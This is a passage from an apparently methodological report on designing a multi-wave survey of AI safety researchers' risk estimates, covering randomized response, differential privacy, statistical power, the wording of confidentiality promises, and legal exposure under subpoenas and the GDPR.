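One remedy is for each respondent to flip the coins once and keep the result for every wave. A respondent whose coins chose the opposite question would answer it every time. As long as the respondent's belief stays on the same side of 10%, later answers only repeat the first, and the observer's belief never rises above 43%.

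However, if the answer changes, the observer knows for certain that the respondent's belief has crossed 10%. The coins still leave some doubt about the direction, but a colleague who remembers that the respondent used to be an optimist can work it out. As with unusual sequences of estimates, the people who change their minds are the most exposed. The team can count exactly how many respondents crossed 10%, and anyone who sees the linked file can tell which records are theirs.

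Few people will remember for a year how two coins landed, so an app or browser would have to store the result. The crosswise model avoids this problem because a mother's birthday does not change. For the same reason, if the team repeats the same harmless question, the model reveals every change in a respondent's answer to the sensitive question.

### RAPPOR and later methods

Google faced this problem when it wanted regular statistics from its Chrome browser, and Erlingsson and colleagues designed RAPPOR to solve it by randomizing twice. For a yes-or-no question, it works roughly as follows:

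1. The software randomizes the true answer once and stores the result. This is the permanent response.
2. For each report, it randomizes the permanent response again and sends only the new result.
3. If the true answer changes, the software creates a permanent response for the new answer. If the old answer returns, it reuses the old response.

An observer who collects many reports can average out the second layer of chance and learn the permanent response, but cannot remove the first layer. If the permanent response is right 75% of the time, the observer's belief stays at or below 43% after any number of reports, provided the true answer stays the same. Because the second layer makes reports vary anyway, a change in them no longer proves that the respondent's belief has changed.

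This protection greatly reduces precision. If both layers preserve the answer 75% of the time, the standard error for 200 respondents rises from 6.7 to 14 points. Chrome could tolerate this because it had daily reports from about 14 million users. When Erlingsson and colleagues simulated how well RAPPOR recovers a bell-shaped distribution, 10,000 reports were too noisy to show the shape, which only began to appear at 100,000.

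RAPPOR also protects people less when their answers change in related ways. Erlingsson and colleagues give the extreme example of asking people every day for their age in days, where each answer determines all the others. Risk estimates are less predictable, but a person's estimate this year is usually a good guide to next year's. For such data, Erlingsson and colleagues suggest dividing a fixed privacy loss among the reports. If a total loss of 1.1 were divided among five waves of the invented survey, p would fall to about 0.55 in each. The standard error would be 32 points for 200 respondents and 16 for all 800, too large to be useful.

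Ding and colleagues later tried to reduce the loss that comes from changing answers. They round each number at random before randomizing it, and reuse the same rounding rule each time. In a simple version, each person has a secret random threshold, and the software records only whether their estimate is above it. A move from 10% to 15% has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold, so small revisions usually stay hidden, but a move from 10% to 60% has a 50% chance. Microsoft used the full method on millions of Windows devices. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that stored responses violate the strict definition of privacy above, because they can be used to distinguish someone whose value keeps changing from someone whose value does not.

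Arcolezi, Palamidessi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Frequency Estimation of Evolving Data Under Local Differential Privacy* that RAPPOR's privacy loss grows with the number of different values a person reports. Their method randomly sorts the possible answers into as few as two groups, separately for each person, and reports only the group. On a 12-point risk scale, someone who gave a different answer in each of five waves could have five times the privacy loss of a single value under RAPPOR, but at most double the single-value loss with two groups. The team can still recover the distribution of answers because it knows how each person's software sorted them.

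*Local Differential Privacy for Evolving Data* (Joseph, Ullman and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which respondents lose less privacy when little has changed. Each respondent's software casts a randomized vote on whether the last published result still looks right, and sends new data only if enough of the votes are no. The privacy loss then depends on how often opinion in the population shifts, rather than on the number of waves.

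This method needs large groups whose members change their answers together. With 800 people in two groups, five waves, a total privacy loss of 1.1 and a 5% chance of failure, its accuracy guarantee requires the smaller group to have more than 570 members, but that group can have at most 400. The method could at best detect a shift across the whole field, and it would not show whose answers had changed.

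With any of these methods, a survey designer must choose whether to protect single answers or a person's whole history. Sopa, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Differentially Private Inference for Longitudinal Linear Regression*, argue that panel data call for protecting the whole history, since each person contributes several related observations. *PLDP-IDS* (2026) notes that doing this by randomizing every report would use up the allowed privacy loss over an endless series. It lets each person choose how much protection they want and for how long, but warns that people with more sensitive data tend to choose more protection. In a survey on AI risk, the most nervous respondents would probably send the noisiest answers, so an analysis that gave noisy answers less weight would underrepresent them.

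### Whether people follow the instructions

Randomized response gives accurate estimates only if respondents follow the coin toss. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2004) combined six studies in which the researchers already knew that every respondent had the sensitive characteristic. On average, randomized response missed it in 38% of cases, compared with 49% for other methods. The advantage is uncertain, since the averages for individual methods have standard errors of 10 percentage points or more, and face-to-face interviews did better than randomized response in two of the six studies.

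Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues also combined 32 studies in which the true answers were unknown to the researchers. Randomized response drew more admissions than other methods on 168 of 226 questions, which researchers usually take as a sign of more honest answers. Its advantage was close to zero for the least sensitive topics and largest for the most sensitive.

But a higher estimate may also come from careless answers. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, tested this by asking 1,685 members of a German online panel about two things almost none of them could have experienced. When asked directly, none of 548 people said they had received a donated organ, and two of 547 said they had had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. The crosswise model gave estimates of 8% and 5%.

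In the same survey, the crosswise model gave an estimate of excessive drinking 12 points higher than a direct question did. Without the two impossible items, that difference would have looked like more honest answers. Höglinger and Diekmann examined several possible causes of the false positives and none explained them all, but people who rushed through the instructions may have contributed.

Random answers pull crosswise estimates toward 50%, as Schnapp explains in *Sensitive Question Techniques and Careless Responding*. In earlier studies, between 2% and 28% of respondents apparently answered randomly. If 10% of AI safety researchers did, a true share of 20% would appear as 23%, and a belief nobody held would appear to have 5% support. The prevalence of rare opinions, such as a risk estimate above 90%, would be the most exaggerated.

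Wolter and Diekmann (2020) report a similar problem with list experiments in *False Positives and the „More-is-Better“ Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*. This may affect Blair and colleagues' figures too, since false positives in the lists would look like under-reporting in the direct answers.

Fear of being misunderstood pushes estimates the other way. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (Vosgerau and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments in which the added noise could make respondents worry that an innocent answer would look like an admission. In several of them, randomized response gave lower and less accurate estimates than direct questions, and some estimates were negative. This can happen because the formula subtracts the "yes" answers that chance should have produced. Suppose 3% of people have something to admit, the forced-response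 coins tell 25% to say "yes", and a fifth of those say "no" instead. Only 21.5% then say "yes", and the estimate is −7%.

The problem disappeared when the behavior was desirable, or when the experimenters merely described it that way. A change that reduced the fear of misinterpretation helped somewhat. In a survey on AI risk, someone at a laboratory may refuse to say "yes" when the coins require it, and someone at an organization that warns about AI may refuse to say "no".

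Ordinary respondents may also find the procedure too complicated. *Measuring Voter Turnout by Using the Randomized Response Technique* (Holbrook and Krosnick, 2010) concluded from one telephone and eight online surveys of American adults that people were either unable or unwilling to carry it out. AI safety researchers would understand the procedure better than most people, but they might be just as impatient with it.

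Other results are favorable. Pacific Standard's *Flipping Coins to Find the Truth* describes a test among voters, 65% of whom had voted against a "personhood" measure, according to official records. Only 40% said so when asked directly, and the article presents coin flips as a good way to reduce such errors. That 25-point error is far above the break-even point for 200 people, so randomized response would be worth using there even with some mistakes. However, a correct total is weaker evidence than it seems, because wrong answers can cancel out. In a separate check on educational qualifications, Höglinger and Diekmann found that false admissions and false denials almost did, so the overall estimate looked right.

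*Secure Survey Design in Organizations* examines respondents who fear how their employer will react, which is closer to a laboratory employee's situation. In theory, such people will ignore the coins, because a "yes" that might be due to chance still looks worse than a "no". The alternative is *hard garbling*, in which the survey system itself changes some "no" answers to "yes", so respondents never have to follow an instruction to incriminate themselves.

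In laboratory experiments, hard garbling conveyed more information than direct questions. Randomized response did much better than the theory predicted, but participants behaved more as predicted once they could learn from other people's results. Panel members also have time to learn this way, so good compliance in the first wave might not last. Hard garbling avoids this problem because the survey software changes the answers, but respondents have to trust the software. For AI risk, it would have to change some answers from "yes" to "no" as well as from "no" to "yes", since either answer could be unwelcome.

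### Paying for honesty

Instead of hiding answers, a survey team can reward people for truthful ones. The difficulty is that nobody can check a belief. The *Bayesian truth serum* gets around this with a second question. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how many others will give each answer. An answer then earns

ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. People also earn points for accurate predictions. Suppose 30% of respondents put the risk above 10%, but on average they predicted that 20% would. A "yes" earns ln(30/20), or 0.41 points, and a "no" loses 0.13. The formula rewards answers that are more common than people expected.

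People tend to treat their own view as evidence of what others think. A researcher whose own estimate is above 10% will usually expect more colleagues to be above 10% than a researcher below it does. The first researcher should therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the average prediction. If everyone else is honest and certain other assumptions hold, answering truthfully therefore gives the highest expected score.

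The best-known test on an expert group was an anonymous survey that asked academic psychologists at major US universities about ten questionable research practices. The organizers emailed 5,964 people, and 2,155 responded. They told one group that they would donate to a charity of the respondent's choice, and that the amount would depend on how truthful the scoring system rated the answers. They promised the control group a donation that did not depend on the score. Paying charities instead of respondents let the organizers keep the survey anonymous.

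In the control group, 15.6% admitted stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted, compared with 22.5% in the group given the serum. For presenting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it, the figures were 27.0% and 35.0%. Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, which could be chance. Admission rates for most of the less serious practices differed little between the groups.

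These results are encouraging because the respondents were working scientists admitting to things that could damage their reputations. But the organizers had no independent record of what the psychologists had done, so they too had to assume that more admissions meant more honesty. They also didn't explain how the formula worked, and told respondents only that it rewarded truth and where to read about it. So the effect may have come from telling respondents that honest answers would benefit a charity, and a simpler promise might have worked as well. Later results are mixed. In experimental philosophy, a preregistered study failed to reproduce an earlier finding that the serum changed people's answers.

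For risk estimates, the serum has an advantage over the accuracy prizes in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, because it can also reward opinions about human extinction. The predictions would also be useful in themselves, because they could show whether researchers consistently underestimate how worried their colleagues are. If they do, that may be one reason they hesitate to voice their own worry.

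However, the serum does not make identification less likely, and a donation of a few dollars will not persuade someone to answer honestly if they fear losing their job. The serum also assumes that respondents start with roughly the same beliefs about the field. A researcher who knows from private conversations that many colleagues have very high estimates could earn more by claiming a high estimate too, whatever they believe.

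In a panel, if the team publishes the first-wave results, most people will predict the same shares for the second wave. If opinion has not changed, every answer will then score close to zero, and honesty will earn no reward. If people expect concern to have risen, they can earn more by reporting a higher estimate even if their own view is the same, and the survey would then record a change that the reward helped create. To avoid this, the team would have to withhold the first results until the second wave closed.

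## How much change a few hundred respondents can show

However a survey team protects its respondents, it has a limited number of answers to compare, and that number determines how large a change of opinion must be before the team can tell it from chance. In the invented survey, 800 of the 2,000 people invited respond, 480 of them respond again a year later, and self-generated codes link both sets of answers for 374 of the 480. Judging by real surveys, the 60% return rate is plausible but the 40% response rate is optimistic.

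### Response and return rates in real surveys

Survey teams that email AI researchers without warning usually get replies from about a fifth of them at most. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 21% response rate for the 2016 survey, although the questionnaire took only 12 minutes and the invitation did not mention its subject. Zhang and colleagues got 20% from the conference authors they surveyed for the first time in 2019, and Grace and colleagues got 15% in 2023. LEAP asks for much more time. Of the 4,013 experts on Murphy and colleagues' recruitment lists, 280 (7%) completed at least one survey, including 57 of the 1,640 from the AI industry (3.5%).

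*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) had a 40% response rate, with 164 complete answers from 406 addresses. But those 406 people had already agreed to take part when interviewers approached them in person at three AI conferences. Surveys of small groups with an interest in the result are better precedents. Bensinger's 2021 survey received responses from 38% of the people invited, and the 2009 PhilPapers survey received them from nearly half of the philosophers invited.

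Some respondents also skip the key question. Of the 524 people who answered Zhang and colleagues' main survey, 214 skipped the forecasting questions, and a few other exclusions left 296 in the analysis. In the invented survey, all 800 give a risk estimate.

Return rates vary with the gap between waves and with who is asking. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) kept 95 of 158 engineers for a second wave, also 60%. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026), a study of a pilot program at a US state transportation department, kept 133 of 175 employees (76%), then dropped nine who had given the same answer to all 16 questions in one of the waves. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) started with 1,999 American adults in September 2026 and retained 70% after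 four weeks and 52% after eight. Zhang and colleagues waited more than three years and got usable pairs from 14% of the original respondents.

If only 20% of the invented field responded and the other rates stayed the same, the team would have 187 linked pairs instead of 374.

### The smallest change the team would usually find

The *minimum detectable change* is the smallest true change that a survey of a given size would usually find. "Usually" conventionally means 80% of the time, and "find" means that the result is statistically significant at the 5% level. For an average, it is

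minimum detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE ≈ 2.8 × SE

where SE is the standard error of the measured change. An estimate counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true change were exactly that large, half of all surveys would fall short of the threshold by chance. The true change has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger for 80% of surveys to pass it.

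With n linked pairs, the standard error of the average change is the standard deviation of the individual changes divided by √n. With two separate groups of n people, it is the standard deviation of the answers multiplied by √(2/n).

As before, suppose that answers have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds and that individual changes over a year have a standard deviation of 1. If the typical estimate is 10%, about two-thirds of answers lie between 1.5% and 45%, and about two-thirds of the people who start at 10% are between 4% and 23% a year later. An estimate of 10% is realistic for at least some questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow.

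With 374 linked pairs, the standard error is 1/√374, or 0.052, and the minimum detectable change is 0.145, equivalent to a rise from 10% to about 11.4%. With two unlinked waves of 480 people each, the standard error is 0.129, so an estimate of 10% would have to rise to about 13.8% for the team to detect the change. To match the precision of the 374 pairs, the team would need 2,992 unlinked answers in each wave, which is 1.5 times the number of people in the field.

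Linking each person's answers helps because researchers differ far more from one another than most of them change in a year, and subtracting the first answer from the second removes the differences between people. The advantage depends on the correlation between the two answers, which is 0.875 under the assumed standard deviations. If it were 0.5, the linked pairs could detect only a rise to 12.9% or more, which is not much better than the unlinked waves.

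If the same 480 people answer both times, the estimate of their average change is equally precise whether or not the team can link each person's answers. But without links, the team can't measure the covariance between the two rounds, so it has to report the wider margin of error. It could borrow a correlation from another panel, but it would then be guessing that AI safety researchers are as consistent as the people in that panel.

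The Forecasting Research Institute's repeated question on the effect of AI by 2040 allows a rough check against real data. If individual changes follow a bell curve, the shares of people who moved up or down by more than a point imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. The panel had only 60 superforecasters, so at least 204 of the 264 people must have been experts. The experts' average rose by 0.20 points, barely more than the minimum detectable change of 0.17 points for 204 people.

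Log-odds are infinite for estimates of 0% and 100%, which is a serious drawback because a quarter of AI Impacts' respondents answered 0% in 2022. The team has to replace such answers with a small number. If someone moves from 0% to 1%, their log-odds rise by 2.3 if the team treats zero as 0.1%, and by 4.6 if it uses 0.01%. A few dozen such people could determine whether the average change is significant, so the team should choose the replacement before it sees the second wave.

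### When the sample is a large part of the field

The usual formulas assume that respondents come from a population so large that the sample hardly reduces it. In a small field, the team can multiply the standard error by

√(1 − n/N)

where N is the size of the field. If all 2,000 people answered, the factor would be zero, because the team would know the field's average and would have nobody left to be uncertain about. For 374 of 2,000 it is 0.90, which lowers the detectable rise only from 11.4% to 11.2%. For 30 pairs from a laboratory with 60 safety researchers it is 0.71, a much larger gain.

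The correction is valid only for statements about the particular people in the field at the time. In the transportation department's pilot, all 175 employees answered the first wave and 133 answered both, so the margin of error for the average change among the 175 would be about half the usual one. An estimate of how such a program would affect employees elsewhere needs the full margin. A team may use the correction to report that the field became more worried in 2026, but not to argue that a certain kind of event makes researchers more worried.

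The correction also removes only the error from not asking everyone. If people's answers vary from day to day, even a complete census contains that noise. If half of the variance in individual changes is noise of this kind, the factor for 374 pairs is 0.95 instead of 0.90. The correction doesn't help if the people who answered differ from those who did not, which is probably the larger problem when 1,626 of the 2,000 are missing from the linked data.

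### What each privacy measure costs

The same calculation can compare ways of protecting respondents. The last column of the table assumes a yes-or-no question, such as whether the risk is above 10%. It also assumes that 20% of people answer "yes" in the first wave and that 10% of people change their answer by the second. With linked answers, the standard error of the net shift is roughly √(0.10/n), because only people who change their answer contribute to it.

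| Design | Answers compared | Detectable rise from 10% | Detectable net shift, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team links everyone by name | 480 pairs | to 11.2% | 4.0 points |
| Key holder, visible codes deter 48 people | 451 pairs | to 11.3% | 4.2 points |
| Credentials, 10% lose their seeds | 432 pairs | to 11.3% | 4.3 points |
| Self-generated codes | 374 pairs | to 11.4% | 4.6 points |
| No linkage | 480 in each wave | to 13.8% | 7.2 points |
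| Randomized response with codes, p = 0.75 | 374 pairs | to about 29% | 18 points |

Hiding names from the analysts barely reduces precision. Even self-generated codes, which lose 106 pairs, raise the detectable change by only 13%, because precision depends on the square root of the number of pairs. False matches raise the detectable change slightly further, from 11.4% to about 11.5%. A team choosing between these methods should therefore worry less about how many people each one loses than about whether those people's opinions differ from those of the people who remain.

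Randomized response makes change much harder to detect than direct questions do, because flipping new coins in each wave makes the standard error four times as large. Even if the 10% of people who switch all moved in the same direction, the team would usually miss the resulting net shift of 10 points. It would need nearly 6,000 pairs to detect a shift of 4.6 points.

Randomized response also removes the benefit of linking each person's answers across waves. If all 480 people answered both waves by randomized response without codes, the team could detect a shift of about 17 points, slightly smaller than the shift it could detect with 374 linked pairs. Codes would therefore add a privacy risk for respondents without helping the team. If respondents reused their first coin toss in every wave, the detectable shift would fall to about 9 points, but the linked file would then show exactly who had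 changed sides.

The 29% in the table is for the method in which a random number determines whether a higher estimate produces a "yes". That method measures the average estimate in percentage points, so its figure is not quite comparable with the log-odds figures above it, but the method would do poorly on any scale.

### Small groups and merged employers

Changes are harder to detect in subgroups than in the field as a whole. If 30 of the linked respondents work at laboratories, the smallest detectable change for them is 0.51, a rise from 10% to about 15.6%. The number could well be lower than 30. In LEAP, only 20 of the 339 experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. With 20 people, the estimate would have to rise from 10% to about 17% for the change to be detectable.

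To make respondents harder to identify, the team could merge the 12 employers into three groups of four. This would reduce the number of combinations of employer, tenure and role from 480 to 120 and raise the average number of people in each combination from about 4 to 17. The survey would lose less information about change if answers at the merged employers shifted together.

| Change to detect | 12 separate employers, 31 pairs each | Three merged groups, 125 pairs each |
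|---|---|---|
| All four employers in a group change equally | 10% to 15.5% at each one | 10% to 12.5% |
| Only one of the four changes | 10% to 15.5% | 10% to 23% |

Merging four employers into one group halves the smallest change the team can detect when all four share it, and doubles the smallest change it can detect when only one employer changes, measured in log-odds. If staff at one laboratory became much more worried after an accident, the team would miss it in the merged group unless the change was very large. If worry rose at two employers and fell at the other two, the merged average might not change at all. But with 31 people per employer, the team could detect only a large change at any one of them even without merging, so merging loses less than it seems to.

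### A test of candor inside the panel

A survey team can use its own panel to test whether joining people's answers across years makes them less candid. In the first wave, it sends everyone the same general link. After a page that everyone sees, the website randomly assigns each of the 800 respondents to one of two versions. One version asks for a self-generated code and explains that the team will join this year's answers to next year's. The other asks for no code and explains that the team will not join the answers. Because the assignment is random, a systematic difference in the estimates must come from the versions.

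To measure candor, the team should randomize at this point rather than in the invitation. If the invitation described the linkage, worried people might decline the linked version more often, and the two groups would no longer be comparable. Randomizing the invitations would be useful for testing whether mentioning the linkage changes the response rate. With 1,000 people invited to each version, the team could usually detect a difference of about 6 points, such as 40% against 46%.

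Survey teams already run experiments like this on the wording of questions. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how likely a milestone was by a given year, and the other half when it would reach a given probability. The first group put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. An effect that large is easy to detect, but the effect of linkage on candor is probably much smaller.

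With 400 people in each version, the standard error of the difference is 0.14 and the minimum detectable gap is 0.40. The team would usually detect a difference if people reported 10% when their answers were linked and 14% when they weren't. If the unlinked group reported 12% instead, the team would find a significant difference only 30% of the time. On a yes-or-no question where 20% say "yes", the detectable gap is about 8 points. Under-reporting averaged 3.5 points in Blair and colleagues' collection of experiments. To detect a gap of that size, the team would need about 2,050 people in each version, which is more than the 2,000 people in the whole field.

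A result of "no significant difference" would therefore not show that people are candid. Even if both groups averaged 10%, the 95% confidence interval for the unlinked version's average in a larger survey would include anything from 8% to 13%. A team that wants to reassure readers should decide beforehand how large a gap it would consider harmless, then check whether the whole confidence interval falls within that limit.

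Grace and colleagues came closer to this standard when they compared two nearly identical questions about AI safety research. With 1,329 respondents, the difference was 0.03 standard deviations and the margin of error was about 0.11, so they had good reason to combine the results. In the invented survey, the margin would be 0.14 standard deviations.

Even with a huge sample, comparing the two groups would not fully test candor, because both might distort their answers equally, for instance if they distrust every promise of privacy. If the groups do differ, respondents may have answered the unlinked version less carefully rather than more candidly. Respondents in a small field may also talk to each other, discover that there are two versions and trust neither.

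The experiment also makes change in the panel harder to detect. Half of the respondents leave no code, so the number of linked pairs falls from 374 to 187 and the smallest detectable change rises from 11.4% to 12.0%. Assigning only 200 of the 800 to the unlinked version would keep about 280 pairs and a detectable change of 11.6%, but the candor test would then need a gap of 10% against nearly 15%.

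In a more sensitive version, the team links everyone in the first wave, and in the second randomly offers half of the returning respondents stronger protection that still allows linkage. For instance, an outside custodian could replace their codes before the analysts see any answers. The team then compares how much each half's answers have changed since the first wave. Individual changes vary less than the answers themselves, so 187 pairs of answers in each half could be enough to detect a difference between 10% and 12.9%. But this tests only people who answered under the weaker protection, and the most fearful have probably left by then.

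### Getting more from the same people

The easiest improvement is probably to ask about the same belief twice in each wave, in different words. Suppose again that half of the variance in individual changes is noise. If the noise in the two questions is independent, averaging them halves it, and the 374 pairs become as informative as 499. The extra question then helps as much as adding 125 respondents, whom the team may be unable to find. The noise is unlikely to be fully independent, since people remember their first answer, so the two questions should be some distance apart.

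A third wave can show how much of the apparent change is noise. If someone answers 10%, 20% and 10%, the 20% may have been a careless entry, which first raised the measured change and then lowered it. Across many people, such errors make successive changes negatively related. If true changes in different years are independent of each other,

Cov(first change, second change) = −(variance of the noise in one answer)

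In the example, the covariance would be −0.25. With 200 people linked across three waves, its standard error would be about 0.07, small enough to distinguish the covariance from zero. Two waves cannot separate noise from real changes of mind, however many people answer. But the assumption of independence may fail. For example, people who overreact to news and then calm down would produce the same pattern as people who answer carelessly.

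Extra waves can also provide a baseline for how much people's answers vary when little happens. The consumer confidence study had a fairly quiet month between its first two waves, then a month with the US midterm elections and a fall in the stock market. Because both events fell between the same two waves, the study can't show which of them caused any larger change in answers. A panel on AI risk will often have this problem, since a year rarely contains only one major event.

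But each wave loses people, and a team's own rules can add to the loss. The consumer study invited people to the third wave only if they had completed both earlier ones. A small field has too few respondents for such a rule, since someone who misses the second wave but answers the third still provides a pair of answers to compare.

Large panels replace the people they lose. *Raking for estimation and inference in panel models with nonignorable attrition* (2025) uses a US panel that regularly recruits new people, called a *refreshment sample*. Of 4,207 respondents, 904 dropped out before the second wave. Comparing those who stayed with the new recruits gave some evidence, though not conclusive, that analyzing only those who stayed would be misleading. The invented survey has already asked everyone in its field to take part. It could recruit only newcomers and people who declined the first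 time, and neither group is a good substitute for the 320 who left.

For small groups, the team can use *partial pooling*, which pulls each group's result toward the average of the whole field, and pulls harder when the group is small or the groups tend to be alike. Suppose the field's estimates rose by 0.1 in log-odds and those of 30 laboratory employees by 0.5. If true changes at different employers typically differ from the field's by 0.2, the best estimate for the laboratory is

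0.1 + 0.2² / (0.2² + 1/30) × (0.5 − 0.1) ≈ 0.32

Partial pooling shrinks a rise from 10% to 15.5% into a rise from 10% to 13.2%. It reduces the average error across all employers, but it will understate the change at a laboratory that really is exceptional. It also requires data on each respondent's employer, which a team won't have if it merged its employer categories before collecting answers.

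### How small samples mislead

The most common mistake is to treat a statistically insignificant change as no change. The 14-year shift among Zhang and colleagues' 49 matched respondents was not significant, and they conclude that the results point to stability. They also ask for a larger panel, but a reader who remembers only "stability" may miss that the result reflects the panel's small size more than the researchers' views.

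Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. Murphy and colleagues report that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts rarely differ significantly in their forecasts. A survey of 76 computer scientists and 76 people from industry would usually detect a gap of about 0.45 standard deviations, which is the difference between 10% and 22% on the invented risk scale. Smaller disagreements could be common without the survey detecting them.

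Checks for biased dropout are often weak too. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* compares the 95 engineers who stayed with the 63 who left on six characteristics, finds no significant difference and suggests that dropout was not systematic. But for a characteristic that half of the engineers share, a comparison of groups this size would usually detect only a difference of about 23 percentage points or more. Anonymity may make even a weak check impossible. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, could not determine whether its 53 respondents favored their own research areas, because their answers were anonymous.

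Significant results from small groups also mislead by exaggerating the true change. Suppose laboratory employees' estimates truly rise from 10% to 12%, and 30 of these employees are in the linked data. The result is significant only if the measured estimate rises from 10% to at least 13.7%, which happens in about one survey in five. Averaged over those surveys, the measured rise is from 10% to 15%, more than twice the true change in log-odds. Even if the team's analysis is sound, announcing only significant results means that every announcement about this group will overstate the change.

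Testing many groups makes it more likely that some result will be significant by chance. If nobody's opinion has changed and the team tests each of 12 employers at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of getting at least one significant result. Dividing the 5% by 12 solves this but raises the smallest change the team can detect at each employer from 15.5% to 17.8%. Zhang and colleagues tested which characteristics of researchers predicted their forecasts and warned that none of the significant results would remain significant after this kind of correction.

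The best protection is to publish a plan before the second wave that specifies the one or two most important comparisons, how the team will treat zeros and which groups it will report. Grace and colleagues registered their analysis in advance, and so did Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues later changed their method of combining forecasts but reported the planned method too. In a small field, a plan also keeps the team's expectations from shaping its analysis, because someone who knows many of the respondents can think of a plausible reason for almost any result.

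Without one, the team might announce after the second wave that concern at the laboratories had risen from 10% to 15%. Part of the excess over the true 12% would come from careless or unusual answers, which people are unlikely to repeat. The third wave would probably show a lower figure, and the team might report that concern had fallen when the laboratories' staff had not changed their minds.

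## What to promise respondents and what to publish

Employers can read every table a survey team publishes, so the team should decide on its publication rules when it writes its promise to respondents. The rules and the promise should stay the same in every wave, since a new promise could change how candidly people answer.

### Wording the promise

If the invented survey uses a key holder and runs for four annual waves, its first page could read:

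> Your answers are confidential but not anonymous, because we will link them to the answers you give in later years. A university data office outside our field keeps the list of names and codes and cannot see your answers. Our three analysts see your answers with a code instead of your name, but they might recognize you from your job or your comments. Outside researchers may study the coded answers on a supervised computer. We will publish results only for groups of at least 10 people. We may summarize comments in our own words, but we will not quote them, publish your individual answers or say who took part. The data office will delete the list by May 31, 2030. Until it does, you can withdraw and we will delete your answers, but we cannot change published results. We will keep the coded answers until 2040. A court could order us or the data office to hand over records. We would tell you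 if the law allowed it, but we might have to comply.

The statement is under 200 words because long assurances can make people suspicious. Some of its clauses restrict the team more than they seem to. For example, a team that promises not to say who took part cannot thank respondents by name or announce the winner of a forecasting prize.

Calling the survey "anonymous" would be false here because the data office and the analysts could together trace every answer to the person who gave it. It would usually be false with self-generated codes too, since colleagues may be able to reconstruct them. A panel could come close to anonymity if it used credentials and didn't ask for comments or background facts, but it could then report results only for the field as a whole.

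A dispute over Anthropic's published interviews shows how respondents and researchers can understand the same promise differently. Li points out that the AI interviewer told participants from the general workforce that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Anthropic told Li that participants had consented and had been advised not to mention identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It then clarified in the dataset's description that they had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts. The full consent process is not public, so outsiders cannot judge how clear it was. But a respondent could easily take "we will not attribute this to you" to mean "nobody will be able to tell it was you". A team that plans to publish individual answers should say so right next to any such reassurance.

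### When a court demands the data

The best-known court test of a confidentiality promise involved the Belfast Project at Boston College. Between 2001 and 2006, its researchers recorded interviews with former members of paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland and promised to keep each one secret until the interviewee died. The project director's contract with the college limited confidentiality to what American law allowed, but the agreement the interviewees signed left out this limit.

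In 2011 the US government, at Britain's request under a legal assistance treaty, subpoenaed interviews from Boston College's Belfast Project that might concern the murder of Jean McConville, whom the IRA had abducted in 1972. Two of the project's researchers tried to block the subpoenas, but a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2012, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2013. The college's own appeal cut the number of interviews it had to hand over from 85 to 11.

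The project had filed its recordings under letters instead of names, but this did not prevent a prosecution. The authorities in Northern Ireland charged Ivor Bell, who they believed was the man recorded as "Z", in connection with the murder. In 2019, five years into the case, a judge ruled that the recordings were unreliable and could not be used as evidence, and the court cleared Bell.

Few prosecutors would want a risk estimate, because it is not evidence of a crime. But a regulator might want a comment about a concealed accident, and so might an employer suing over a breach of confidentiality. The team can reduce this legal risk by not asking about such things and by deleting the list of names on a date set in advance. Deleting the list after a subpoena arrives could itself be a crime. Keeping it in another country is not enough protection, because the British authorities used a treaty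 to get the Belfast interviews from the United States.

Some American researchers can get stronger protection from a *Certificate of Confidentiality*. A certificate forbids them to disclose identifiable, sensitive information in legal proceedings without the participant's consent, and courts may not admit that information as evidence. Since 2017 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has automatically issued certificates for research it funds that collects such information. Under the law, this information includes answers without names if there is even a very small risk that someone could work out who gave them.

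Other researchers can apply, but the certificates are meant for health-related research, and a privately funded survey about AI risk may not qualify. Certificates also have exceptions, such as for laws that require researchers to report certain diseases. They do not bind foreign courts, so a certificate would not stop a British court from ordering a key holder in London to hand over a list. A certificate also does not help if a thief copies the files or a reader works out someone's answer from a published table. American courts have rarely tested these certificates. A team that has applied for one should not mention it to respondents until it is granted.

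### Coded answers under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to *personal data*, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A recent case about a failed Spanish bank tested whether this includes opinions stored under codes. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body for failing banks, had invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. According to datenschutz notizen, the SRB had replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back to people. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

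On September 4, 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a personal opinion is closely linked to the person who expresses it, so there was no need to examine the comments' content or purpose to show that they related to their authors (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). But coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people.

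The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because the duty to inform them arose when it collected the comments, and it could identify the authors then. A survey team in the same position has to tell respondents in the first wave who will receive their answers, even if the recipients will see only codes. This is why the sample promise mentions outside researchers.

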